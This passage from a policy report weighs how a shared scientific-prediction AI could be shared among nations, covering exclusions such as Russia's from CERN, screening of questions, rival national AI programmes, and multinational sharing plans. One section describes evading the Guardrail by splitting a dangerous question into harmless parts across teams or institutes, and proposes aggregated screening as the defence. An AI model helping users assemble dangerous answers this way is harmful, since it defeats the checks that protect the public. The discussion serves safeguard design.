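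Russia's own officials helped shut its scientists out of CERN. Some physicists had hoped Russians could keep working there by joining JINR, but Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute and is close to President Putin, forbade his staff to do so and called the idea a Western scheme. He said the break with CERN was "basically a gift" because it brought trained people home.

### ITER, eROSITA and SESAME

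Kovalchuk is more willing to work with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. In June 2026 he signed an agreement with its director-general on joint research and training young scientists, according to ITER (2026).

Russia is one of ITER's seven founding members, and Science|Business reports that the founding agreement lets members leave voluntarily but has no provision for excluding them. Russia contributes 9.1% of the project, including a large magnet coil and devices that heat the plasma, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* reports that ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says no member's contribution is indispensable but finding replacements can cause delays. The project is already years late. Members of the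 European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out its reliance on Russia in ITER.

Many of the same European governments pay for both CERN and ITER, so the difference seems to depend more on contracts and equipment than on principle. Ending an observer's fixed-term agreement is much easier than ending a permanent membership. The founders of a shared predictor would therefore have to write any exclusion clause before countries joined. The clause should also cover funding, because excluding country C would take $2 million from the example facility's $10 million budget.

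Exclusion can set back research in the country that imposes it. The German X-ray telescope eROSITA flies on a Russian spacecraft, and its German operators switched it off two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when it had completed only four of its eight planned surveys of the sky. A Russian telescope on the same spacecraft kept working.

SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, has taken the opposite approach. Its members have included Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority, although Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel. SESAME shows that scientists can share an instrument while their governments are enemies, but there is little sign that this has made the governments less hostile. Membership also didn't protect Iran from sanctions, which at times prevented it from paying its contribution.

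### The case for excluding a state, and the case against

Exclusion can be used to sanction a government. Supporters of CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russia point out that Russian institutes publicly backed the war, so continuing to work with them could look like acceptance. One objection is that individual scientists didn't start the war and may oppose it. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN signed an open letter against the invasion.

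Security is a separate argument. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative on the CERN Council, warned that JINR gave Russian spies a way to reach the latest scientific advances. CERN replied that its research is peaceful and transparent. This is a good reply for published results, but people also learn how to build detectors and electronics, and those skills can have military uses. Sending scientists home doesn't remove what they have learned, and the physicist Sasha Glazov fears that young Russians who can't work at CERN may use their skills for the military instead.

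A third argument is solidarity with the country under attack. LB.ua's *Відправити в бан. Як змусити російську науку платити за війну* (2026) reports that Anna Kuzemko, a Ukrainian vegetation scientist, says she is not allowed to publish with anyone affiliated with an institution in the aggressor state. She asked four Russian contributors to a study of European meadows to leave out their affiliations. One agreed. Others refused or did not reply, and one who refused said Russian scientists were the war's main victims. A project that admits Russian institutions may therefore exclude Ukrainians, so refusing nobody isn't always possible.

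A predictor would avoid some of this conflict, because two teams can send it questions without becoming co-authors or even knowing about each other.

Opponents of exclusion also want to preserve contact. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, sees the JINR agreement as a useful channel of communication. But Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union and its successors, supports a boycott if JINR is helping the war effort. He distinguishes the Cold War from a "hot war" and expects relations to resume when the fighting ends.

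### What the exclusions changed

The effect on research is hard to measure. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, believed that departing scientists had handed over their knowledge in most cases, but said there might be exceptions where science would suffer. He was judging his own laboratory's preparations before most of the effects could appear. Kuzemko removed 6,000 of more than 300,000 descriptions of plant communities from her study. Removing them cut only about 2% of the data but left Russia out of the study, which matters more if the aim is to compare regions.

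There is no good evidence that CERN's decision influenced Russian policy towards Ukraine, and any effect would be very hard to separate from those of the war and much larger sanctions. Kovalchuk used the break to argue for scientific isolation. El Español's *Rusia cambia de aliados* (2026) reports that Russia's science ministry has since told universities to check whether trips to 49 "unfriendly" countries are advisable before scientists accept invitations. CERN's decision may not have caused that policy, but the policy suggests that Russia's government didn't see lost contact as a reason to change course. Security and solidarity are therefore stronger grounds for exclusion than the prospect of changing a government's behaviour.

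### Screening passports or screening questions

Screening by nationality misses some dangerous users and blocks many harmless ones. A question about how to make a virus more infectious is dangerous whatever the user's nationality, and a question about crop yields is usually harmless even when it comes from a citizen of a hostile country.

Suppose 60 of the example facility's 1,200 teams come from country D, and two of the 60 would misuse an answer. Four of the other 1,140 teams would too. A team from D is almost ten times as likely to be dangerous as a team from elsewhere. But excluding D stops only two of the six dangerous teams and shuts out 58 harmless ones.

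The facility could instead admit all the teams to the competition and screen their questions. Suppose 20 of the year's 10,000 questions are dangerous, and the Guardrail catches 90% of those but also withholds 1% of the harmless answers. It would stop 18 dangerous questions and wrongly withhold about 100 answers from teams in many countries. A team that lost one answer could still ask its other 49 questions. These error rates are invented, and a real Guardrail could be much worse, but refusals would at least depend on the question, which is the source of the harm.

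The best reply is that a user can split a dangerous question into harmless parts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, as before, and a team divides a question into five parts that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.2. Each part passes, but if the effects add up, the total is 1.0, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. A Guardrail that included the team's earlier questions in the total would withhold the third part, which would bring the total to 0.6.

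A government could get around this by having five institutes each ask one part of the question. Kovalchuk's ban and the ministry's travel instructions show how much control a state can have over its researchers. Both were restrictions, which differ from secretly getting scientists to ask particular questions, but a government with that much power could probably do that too.

This is a good reason to record where users work, but it doesn't require excluding them all. The operator could use affiliations to decide which questions to add together, then refuse an answer if the combined risk was too high. But if it combined a whole country's questions, 50 unrelated chemists whose questions each raised the log-odds by 0.01 would together reach the threshold. Grouping teams that share an employer or a funder, or that ask closely related questions, would cause fewer false alarms.

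The Guardrail would also have to account for published answers. Otherwise someone could collect four of the five parts from the public library and ask only for the last.

Some institutions would still be too risky to admit. If an institute designs weapons, or repeatedly gives false information about its users, the operator can't rely on what it says about a question's purpose. Excluding a whole country on security grounds makes sense mainly when its government controls its institutes so closely that the operator can't rely on assurances from any of them.

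### Who reviews a refusal?

Vague rules make refusals hard to review. A Russian scientist complained of discrimination to the ethics committee of the International Association for Vegetation Science. The committee replied that discrimination was unacceptable but that the war made each case different. According to LB.ua, the dispute ended with a Ukrainian researcher being removed from the paper. Kuzemko and her colleagues have since proposed a clearer rule. If the UN General Assembly has found a country to be an aggressor, the association would advise that country's scientists to publish as independent researchers and would not count this as discrimination.

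For a predictor, different kinds of refusal should have different reviewers. Excluding a state is a political decision, so the full board should hear the country, make the decision and publish its reasons. A refused institution or person should be able to answer the evidence before an independent panel, as far as secrecy allows. If a question is refused, a second specialist could repeat the risk assessment without knowing the first result or the team's nationality. If reviewers withheld 100 answers a year and half the teams appealed, the repeat assessments would take about 50 days at the earlier rate of one day per question. The explanation given to a team might have to be brief, because describing exactly why an answer is dangerous could reveal part of it.

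### How an exclusion ends

CERN imposed its first measures "until further notice". Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reports that CERN's Council said in 2022 it stood ready to take further decisions in light of developments in Ukraine. That gave Russia no test it could meet. "When the war ends" is also unclear, since a ceasefire, a withdrawal and a peace treaty could be years apart. International sport has the same difficulty. EUalive's *Russia's sports comeback hits a European wall* reports that European opposition to Russia's return was growing in November 2026, and that the European Commission was proposing further restrictions on Russian teams.

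The voting rule could also make an exclusion last longer than most members want. Suppose a predictor's board has 23 members and needs two-thirds, or 16 votes, both to exclude a country and to readmit it. Eight members could then keep the country out indefinitely. If the exclusion instead expired after two years unless 16 members renewed it, eight members could let the country back in. Expiry is the better default for a sanction, because its supporters have to justify it again. For a security risk, the board might reasonably require evidence that the danger has passed before readmitting the country.

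When the board excludes a country, it should state the conditions for readmission, such as withdrawing from occupied territory or letting inspectors check how institutes use their answers. It could readmit doctoral students and scientists without military ties first, then institutions that pass an inspection, and restore the government's vote last. The board should also set a date to review each question it refuses, because a new vaccine or better defences could make the answer safe to release.

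## Does refusing access lead countries to build rivals?

A country that loses access to a predictor, or only fears losing it, may build its own. The new system might have no Guardrail, which would undo the first operator's restrictions on dangerous answers. This is a common argument against refusing anyone. Its strength depends on what a substitute would cost, how good it would be, and whether the country would have built it anyway.

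### Build or rely

Suppose access to a shared predictor is worth A a year to a country and costs it f. With probability q, the operator or its host government cuts the country off for the year after it has paid. Relying on the facility is then worth (1 − q)A − f on average. A national system provides a fraction s of the value at a cost of C a year, so it is worth sA − C. The country builds when

sA − C > (1 − q)A − f

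or, rearranged,

q > 1 − s + (C − f)/A

If A = 100, f = 10 and s = 0.7, a national system with a cost C of 40 is worth 30 after that cost, and the country builds it once q, the risk of losing access, exceeds 0.6. If C falls to 20, the country builds once q exceeds 0.4. Countries put up with less risk of losing access as the technology gets cheaper.

After an outright refusal, a country no longer pays f, and it builds a rival system if the value it would get from that system, sA, exceeds the cost of building it, C. If C is 40, a country that values access at 100 builds, because its own system would give it 70. A country that values access at 50 would get only 35, so it goes without.

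The model leaves out prestige and military secrecy, either of which can make a government want its own system even if access is certain. A defence ministry would not send weapons questions to a facility whose reviewers and host government might read them.

A country can also use the shared facility and keep a national system as a backup. With C at 20, doing both is the best choice when q is between about 0.29 and 0.67, so the country starts building well before q reaches 0.4. The model also leaves out time. A national system may take many years to build, so governments have to act on what they expect, before any refusal.

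### Five programmes and five refusals

If a refusal caused a programme, the programme should have started afterwards.

| Programme | Start | Refusal | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | plutonium reactor authorised in December 1945 | US McMahon Act, August 1946 | 1952 |
| Chinese atomic bomb | decision in January 1955 | Soviet Union ends its aid, 1959–60 | 1964 |
| Indian supercomputers | first research machine in 1986, national centre in 1988 | US refuses a powerful Cray computer, about 1987 | 1991 |
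| Indian cryogenic rocket engines | full-scale project in 1994 | Russia cancels the technology transfer, 1993 | 2014 |
| Chinese space station | crewed space programme approved in 1992 | US Wolf Amendment, 2011 | 2021 |

The McMahon Act of 1946 probably strengthened British ministers' resolve to build an atomic bomb, but it didn't give them the idea. British scientists had worked on the American wartime bomb, and the Act ended the exchange. The historian Andrew Brown notes that passing on restricted nuclear data became punishable by death. He dates Britain's contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945, almost a year before the Act, and a British Academy chronology shows ministers authorising the reactor that December. *The decision to build a British atomic bomb* (History of Government blog, 2022) describes an "atomic bias" in the ministers' committee from the start. The ministers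 formally decided to develop a bomb in January 1947, after the Act.

In October 1946 two of those ministers had objected that Britain couldn't afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and won the argument. Building the bomb also helped Britain regain access. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after British hydrogen bomb tests. A government that has been refused access might therefore build a rival partly to bargain for access.

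In 1955, China's leaders decided to build a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union gave them a great deal of help and promised them a sample weapon, but it withheld the sample in June 1959 and recalled its experts the next year. China gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the refusal. The refusal clearly angered China's leaders, but the programme was already four years old, and Chinese engineers finished it using plants that Soviet experts had helped design.

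India's supercomputers are a mixed case. The United States refused to sell India the Cray it wanted, fearing military use, but sold it a weaker one for weather forecasting. A state aeronautics laboratory had already begun work on a parallel computer, so the refusal didn't start Indian research. But it probably led the government to set up a national centre in 1988, which produced its first supercomputer in 1991. That machine used British processors, so India still depended on a foreign chip supplier.

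The rocket engines are the clearest example of a refusal leading to a new programme. These cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen. India's space agency had done some early research on them before it agreed in 1991 to buy engines and the know-how from Russia. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and under American pressure Russia agreed to supply only the engines. India started a full-scale project of its own and flew Russian engines in the meantime. Its own engine first worked in flight in January 2014, about 20 years later.

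The Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from working bilaterally with China without special approval, came too late to explain China's space station programme, although people often say it pushed China to build the station. China had planned a station since 1992 and approved construction in 2010, a year before the amendment. The United States had also kept China out of the International Space Station before 2011, which may have made China more determined to build its own.

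Three of the five programmes clearly predated the refusal, one partly did, and one mostly followed it. All five succeeded, and countries that gave up after a refusal rarely appear in such lists, so these cases can't show how often refusal leads to a rival.

### When help spreads the capability

South Korea did abandon its weapons effort after France's agreement to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium collapsed in 1976 under American pressure. It now has a large nuclear power industry that runs on imported enriched uranium. But it also depended on American troops for its defence, so defying the United States would have put much more than the plant at risk.

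Granting access can create rivals too. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. In the model's terms, help lowers C and raises s.

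*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to get them. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies, and that sanctions hurt more when a country depends on foreign suppliers for its electricity.

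These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted all kinds of cooperation agreements and Miller counted power programmes. Both used historical data in which suppliers chose whom to help, so neither can fully separate the effect of the help from the reasons for giving it.

Answering a question about how to build a better AI system would be a predictor's closest equivalent to training a nuclear scientist. A country could also collect thousands of ordinary answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. The operator could treat questions about AI design as sensitive and watch for bulk copying. Miller's argument suggests it should also make access valuable enough that losing it would hurt, and withdraw it from any country caught building an unsafe system.

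William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, has modelled a similar bargain over nuclear weapons. He argues that rivals can offer concessions that credibly persuade a rising state not to build the bomb. Query units could serve as such a concession, but compliance would be hard to check because a data centre for training a rival AI looks much like any other.

### The nuclear fuel bank

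Nuclear suppliers have tried to reduce q directly. A country with reactors needs enriched uranium, and if it fears that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons, it may build an enrichment plant. The same plant can make material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. Governments and an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett contributed about $150 million. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, roughly a full load for one large reactor. A member country can buy from the reserve if its supply fails and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. The country must pay the market price and be in good standing with the inspectors, but it doesn't have to give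 up its right to enrich uranium.

One reactor load would not help a large nuclear programme for long, and somebody still has to turn the uranium into fuel rods that fit the reactor. Most customers also had little reason to worry, since several companies in different countries sell enriched uranium. This competition probably reassures them more than the bank does.

The bank is least useful to the countries that cause most concern. Iran invested in a French-led enrichment company in the 1970s, received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, and has cited this to justify building its own plants. A government in a long dispute with inspectors could hardly count on being in good standing when it needed fuel, and Iran also seems to have wanted more from enrichment than electricity.

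Some developing countries worried that guaranteed nuclear fuel would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. No country voted against the fuel bank in 2010, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Poorer countries might be equally wary of guaranteed queries to a predictor if they came with pressure not to develop AI themselves.

### Chinese AI under the chip controls

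The best evidence on refusing countries access to AI technology comes from chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced processors that companies use to train large models.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tracked forks, which are copies of public code that programmers make to change it. Around major US policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around chip controls. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing.

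This is an association, and popular Chinese releases in the same period could explain some of it. The difference is also small in absolute terms, about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and copying code is far from building a rival. Jin and colleagues show that China's government had promoted open technology since 2015 and had made self-reliance a national priority before the 2022 controls. As with Britain's bomb, the policy came before the refusal, although the refusal may have strengthened it.

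Chinese firms also got round the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing through cloud services and speeding up their own development, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

The controls have still held Chinese developers back. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations. As of October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26, a common regulatory threshold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) says that Huawei's best AI chip is still weaker than Nvidia's, but that the gap will probably not last, because export controls have seldom stopped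 a technology from spreading in the long run.

Two hacking tests give rough and very different estimates of s. British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. That suggests an s of about 0.6. On a harder test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged 20, so s was zero. Neither figure would transfer directly to science, because both tests concern hacking and the American models ran without their usual safeguards.

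### What other countries have built

The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models gave governments a reason to raise their estimate of q. France's president warned that Europe couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. In May, after Anthropic had refused EU regulators access to Mythos, Semafor reported that the French company Mistral was in talks with European banks about a similar model for cybersecurity. Those were talks about a product, and a Business Standard column in July said Mistral had recently lost a lot of ground.

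The table separates what countries had from what they were still planning in mid-2026, using Woodward and Rogoyski's account.

| | Already working | Still planned | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | shared public supercomputers | four or five centres with about 100,000 AI chips each | imported chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models | a five-gigawatt AI campus | US chips and export conditions |
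| UK | Isambard-AI supercomputer | a national open-weight model in late 2026, a larger supercomputer in 2030 | US models and chips |
| India | Sarvam models in Indian languages | more models and computing | foreign capital and chips |

All of these programmes were under way before the June order, so none began as a response to it. None had produced an independent equivalent of the best American models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. They conclude that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independent capability at the frontier.

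Cost is the main reason. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion to train a single leading model in late 2027, while running an existing open-weight model on national computers costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a country can always match an older model cheaply.

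That doesn't necessarily make building more attractive. Suppose C falls from 40 to 20 while the leading system improves so much that s falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The country still builds only when q exceeds 0.6, because the cheaper system has become a worse substitute.

Switching suppliers is usually easier than building a rival. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI. Both are commentaries and offer little data on how many customers have switched. Switching also requires a second supplier, and a scientific predictor may not have one at first.

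### China considers limits of its own

A country that switches to Chinese models risks losing access to those too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed restrictions with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, wants China to build its own equivalent of Mythos. Both the restrictions and the Chinese equivalent are only proposals so far.

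On 16 October the government published a draft. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

The draft is milder than it first appears. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would not cover technology that is already public, or foreigners who use Chinese models through apps and websites. Open-source exports could get automatic licences. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal noted on 17 November that the list was still a draft, although companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

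Export rules can't recall copies of a model that people abroad have already downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that American chip controls can slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has finished. A government that wants a dependable fallback should therefore keep its own copy of an open-weight model and enough processors to run it, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. They also recommend having at least two independent suppliers. As the copy aged, s would fall each year unless the government could get a newer one.

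### Promises that would lower q

Good relations with the host country may not be enough to reassure a predictor's users. The United States long kept the ability to deny GPS, its satellite navigation system, to others. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. Many phones now use both, so Europe got a backup without giving up GPS.

A treaty could limit the host government's power to interfere by listing the only grounds for cutting a country off and requiring a hearing and a year's notice except in an emergency. A contract with the company that runs the predictor would offer weaker protection. Anthropic's customers had none when the company had to obey a government order. The host could break a treaty too, so other members should be able to withhold something from it, such as its share of query units or equipment it needs.

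Running the predictor in several countries would make it harder for one government to cut off everyone else. Suppose a country puts q, its chance of losing access, at 0.5 with a single host. With C at 20, it builds a rival. If a second host could serve it equally well and made its decisions independently, the chance of losing both would be 0.25, and the country would rely on the facility. But if both hosts used American chips that needed American permission, one order might stop both, and q would stay close to 0.5.

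The third safeguard is a copy in escrow, which a neutral party keeps and switches on if the host breaks the agreement. If the copy preserved 80% of the value of access, then at a q of 0.5 the country would lose 10 a year on average instead of 50, the same loss as at a q of 0.1 without the copy. The neutral party would have to update the copy each time the developers retrained the predictor, test it regularly, and have enough processors ready to run it.

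Each copy is another target for thieves, and anyone who stole the Predictor could run it without the Guardrail. The escrow agent should therefore run the copy at a secure centre with the same safety checks, and never give it to the country that has lost access. This would protect a country from a host that acted arbitrarily, but not from being excluded by the members under the treaty's own rules, and a government that expects to be excluded has the most reason to build a rival.

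## What plans exist for sharing frontier AI among nations?

A treaty or an escrow copy can only protect access that a country already has, and no international body yet guarantees any country the use of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many plans for sharing exist. They concern general AI rather than a scientific predictor, but a predictor's operator would have to choose among the same things to share.

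*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides these plans into sharing resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table adds joint ownership and splits access in two, because a country with its own copy of a model can't be cut off from it.

| What countries share | Who decides | Who pays | Who gets in | What recipients must accept |
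|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | the donor or a common fund | AI companies or taxpayers | mostly poorer countries | the donor's priorities |
| Computing | the owner of the processors | governments, companies, charities | approved developers | checks on how they use it |
| Use of a model through a service | the developer and its government | users, perhaps with a subsidy | users in countries the developer serves | safeguards, and the risk of losing access |
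| The model itself | the developer, once | the developer trains it, users pay to run it | anyone, if it is public | a licence |
| Joint ownership | the member governments | the members | founders and those they admit | contributions and common rules |

### Why a leading country might share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology for itself. Both fit developing countries' claims of need and fairness. The third is the self-interest of the leading country, which may want other countries to follow its safety standards, support its export controls or buy from its companies.

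A country's motive for sharing AI affects what it offers. A government that wants customers will subsidise its own companies' models, which does little for anyone who wants to build their own models. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. China lists "shared benefits" among the three basic principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) see the rivalry between these two countries as a major influence on how AI's benefits spread.

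An offer to share AI can also last longer if sharing serves the leading country's own interests. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology. Other countries would get AI benefits in return for following safety rules and keeping dangerous models from outsiders. If the leading country stopped sharing, it would lose those commitments.

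### Money, computing or access

Money is the most flexible thing to share, since a government can spend it on AI, laboratories or something else. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever pass a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world economic output. The company has to make the promise early, while such profits are remote and the promise seems cheap, and make it legally binding, because keeping it could be extremely expensive. OpenAI began with a similar plan that capped investors' returns and would send any excess to a nonprofit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to move away from this to attract investors.

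Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, but their record on aid is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, so payments would rise with the industry's profits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that aid often comes with conditions and causes distortions. They think providing technology can work better, and cite mobile phones, which helped people in poor countries earn a living, learn and get health information. People could use a phone straight away, but a scientist usually has to test a predictor's answer before anyone benefits from it.

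A donor can share computing by opening a pool of processors to approved users or by paying their cloud bills. Cloud credits need no building or hardware. The provider can check whether a customer seems to be training a dangerous model, and can withdraw the credits at any time. Computing is of little use without people who can program it, and Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

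Access through a service requires the least from the recipient, but it still costs money. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments can help finance purchases. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, less than the example facility costs to run for one year.

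Developers also decide which countries to serve. At the start of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their main chatbots.

### The Oxford framework and the India summit

Adan and colleagues define benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their December 2025 framework therefore includes limits on dangerous capabilities alongside money, technology transfer and training. It also sets out what recipient countries need before they can use these benefits.

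Technology transfer can conflict with limits on dangerous capabilities. Engineers who learn to adapt a general model for farming advice could use the same skills to remove its safeguards. The conflict should be milder for a predictor, because its operator can supply answers and teach laboratory methods without teaching anyone how to build another one.

A workshop in Oxford in September 2025 turned some of these ideas into proposals for India's AI summit the following February. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes them. ("Global Majority" is a term for the countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.)

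The largest proposal was for a public AI infrastructure through which countries would share small, efficient models and multilingual data that each could adapt for health, farming or schools. India's national supercomputers could host the first hub, which would give out computing credits and train developers from partner countries. Other proposals included patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, and copyright exceptions for research. The workshop also proposed that researchers from these countries lead a report on how AI had helped and harmed people there, because harms such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling are poorly documented.

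The workshop asked the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models, representative data and responsible licensing. The summit's charter is voluntary and does not oblige governments to act.

The UN has so far offered mainly a forum rather than funding. Dennis and colleagues suggest using its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to decide who would get what, though they worry that UN processes often move too slowly for AI. Many countries have no other forum. In a UN sample of seven non-UN AI governance initiatives, 118 countries took part in none, while the G7 countries took part in all seven.

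### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together with companies. He expects the cost to leave few alternatives. At the growth rate he assumes, the largest training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

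The partnership is the last of four institutions. Each country would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency would then certify the national systems, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. The partnership would carry out the largest runs at heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, and absorb other projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

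Belfield argues that a joint project among allied countries could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or a large technology company. It would give allies a voice they don't have now, but countries outside the alliance might see it as a closed club, especially if the alliance also controlled their supply of chips.

Once the partners had a model, they would have to decide where to run it. They could keep it at one central site and let members send in questions, which would require only one set of safeguards. But if the site were in the United States, an order like the one in June 2026 could cut off the other members. Alternatively, the partners could license an operator in each member country to run a copy under the same rules. An American order would not stop copies already abroad, although Washington could withhold updates.

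More copies mean more places to steal the model from. If, hypothetically, each site had a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, ten independent sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Two or three licensed operators would probably be a better compromise than one in every member country.

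Belfield built the plan's first stage on existing rules, including a US executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which weakened this stage of the plan.

### A model built by everyone else

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, termed "bridge powers", build frontier AI without the United States or China. Yoshua Bengio, who also works on Scientist AI, contributed to the plan, but it covers AI in general.

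Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries otherwise have to either rely on American or Chinese models or avoid them and fall behind economically and militarily. If they rely on these models, the supplier can copy their data, hold back its best systems or end the service.

The economic argument for working together is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. The blueprint projects that a leading training run might cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten equal partners would pay $660 million each, and each could pay for its own use afterwards. Members would govern the project jointly and have guaranteed access to the resulting model.

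It is less clear that the partners could afford to keep up. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. The blueprint depends on the EU's planned AI centres being ready by 2027. It values the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, but projects that a single leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partners probably need to invest much more, and want them to concentrate on approaches that don't depend on matching American spending.

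They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left those countries for American companies. These researchers might have a reason to return, but the figure doesn't show how many would.

A cheaper option is to use open-weight models. The blueprint says some of these trail closed models by only about three months, though it also gives a typical lag of more than six months. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to grow if governments stop companies from publishing their most capable models for security reasons. They also note that licences can prohibit uses a government cares about. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses.

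The case for building is stronger for a scientific predictor, because no open-weight version exists to use instead. The blueprint would still do little for the poorest countries, because it is a plan for countries that can contribute processors, researchers or data. A country with few of these would have to ask the members for access.

### A CERN for AI

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would bring researchers from many countries together in one laboratory. Some would also ban the most powerful models everywhere else. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several of these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One would reserve models trained with more than 10^24 operations for an international consortium. Another would set that threshold at 10^23 and ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25, even in the shared laboratory.

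Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figures. That is 20 times the higher of the two thresholds for a shared laboratory, so companies would have to hand over or stop developing models like those they already sell. The United States and China would both have to agree to this, and neither seems close to doing so.

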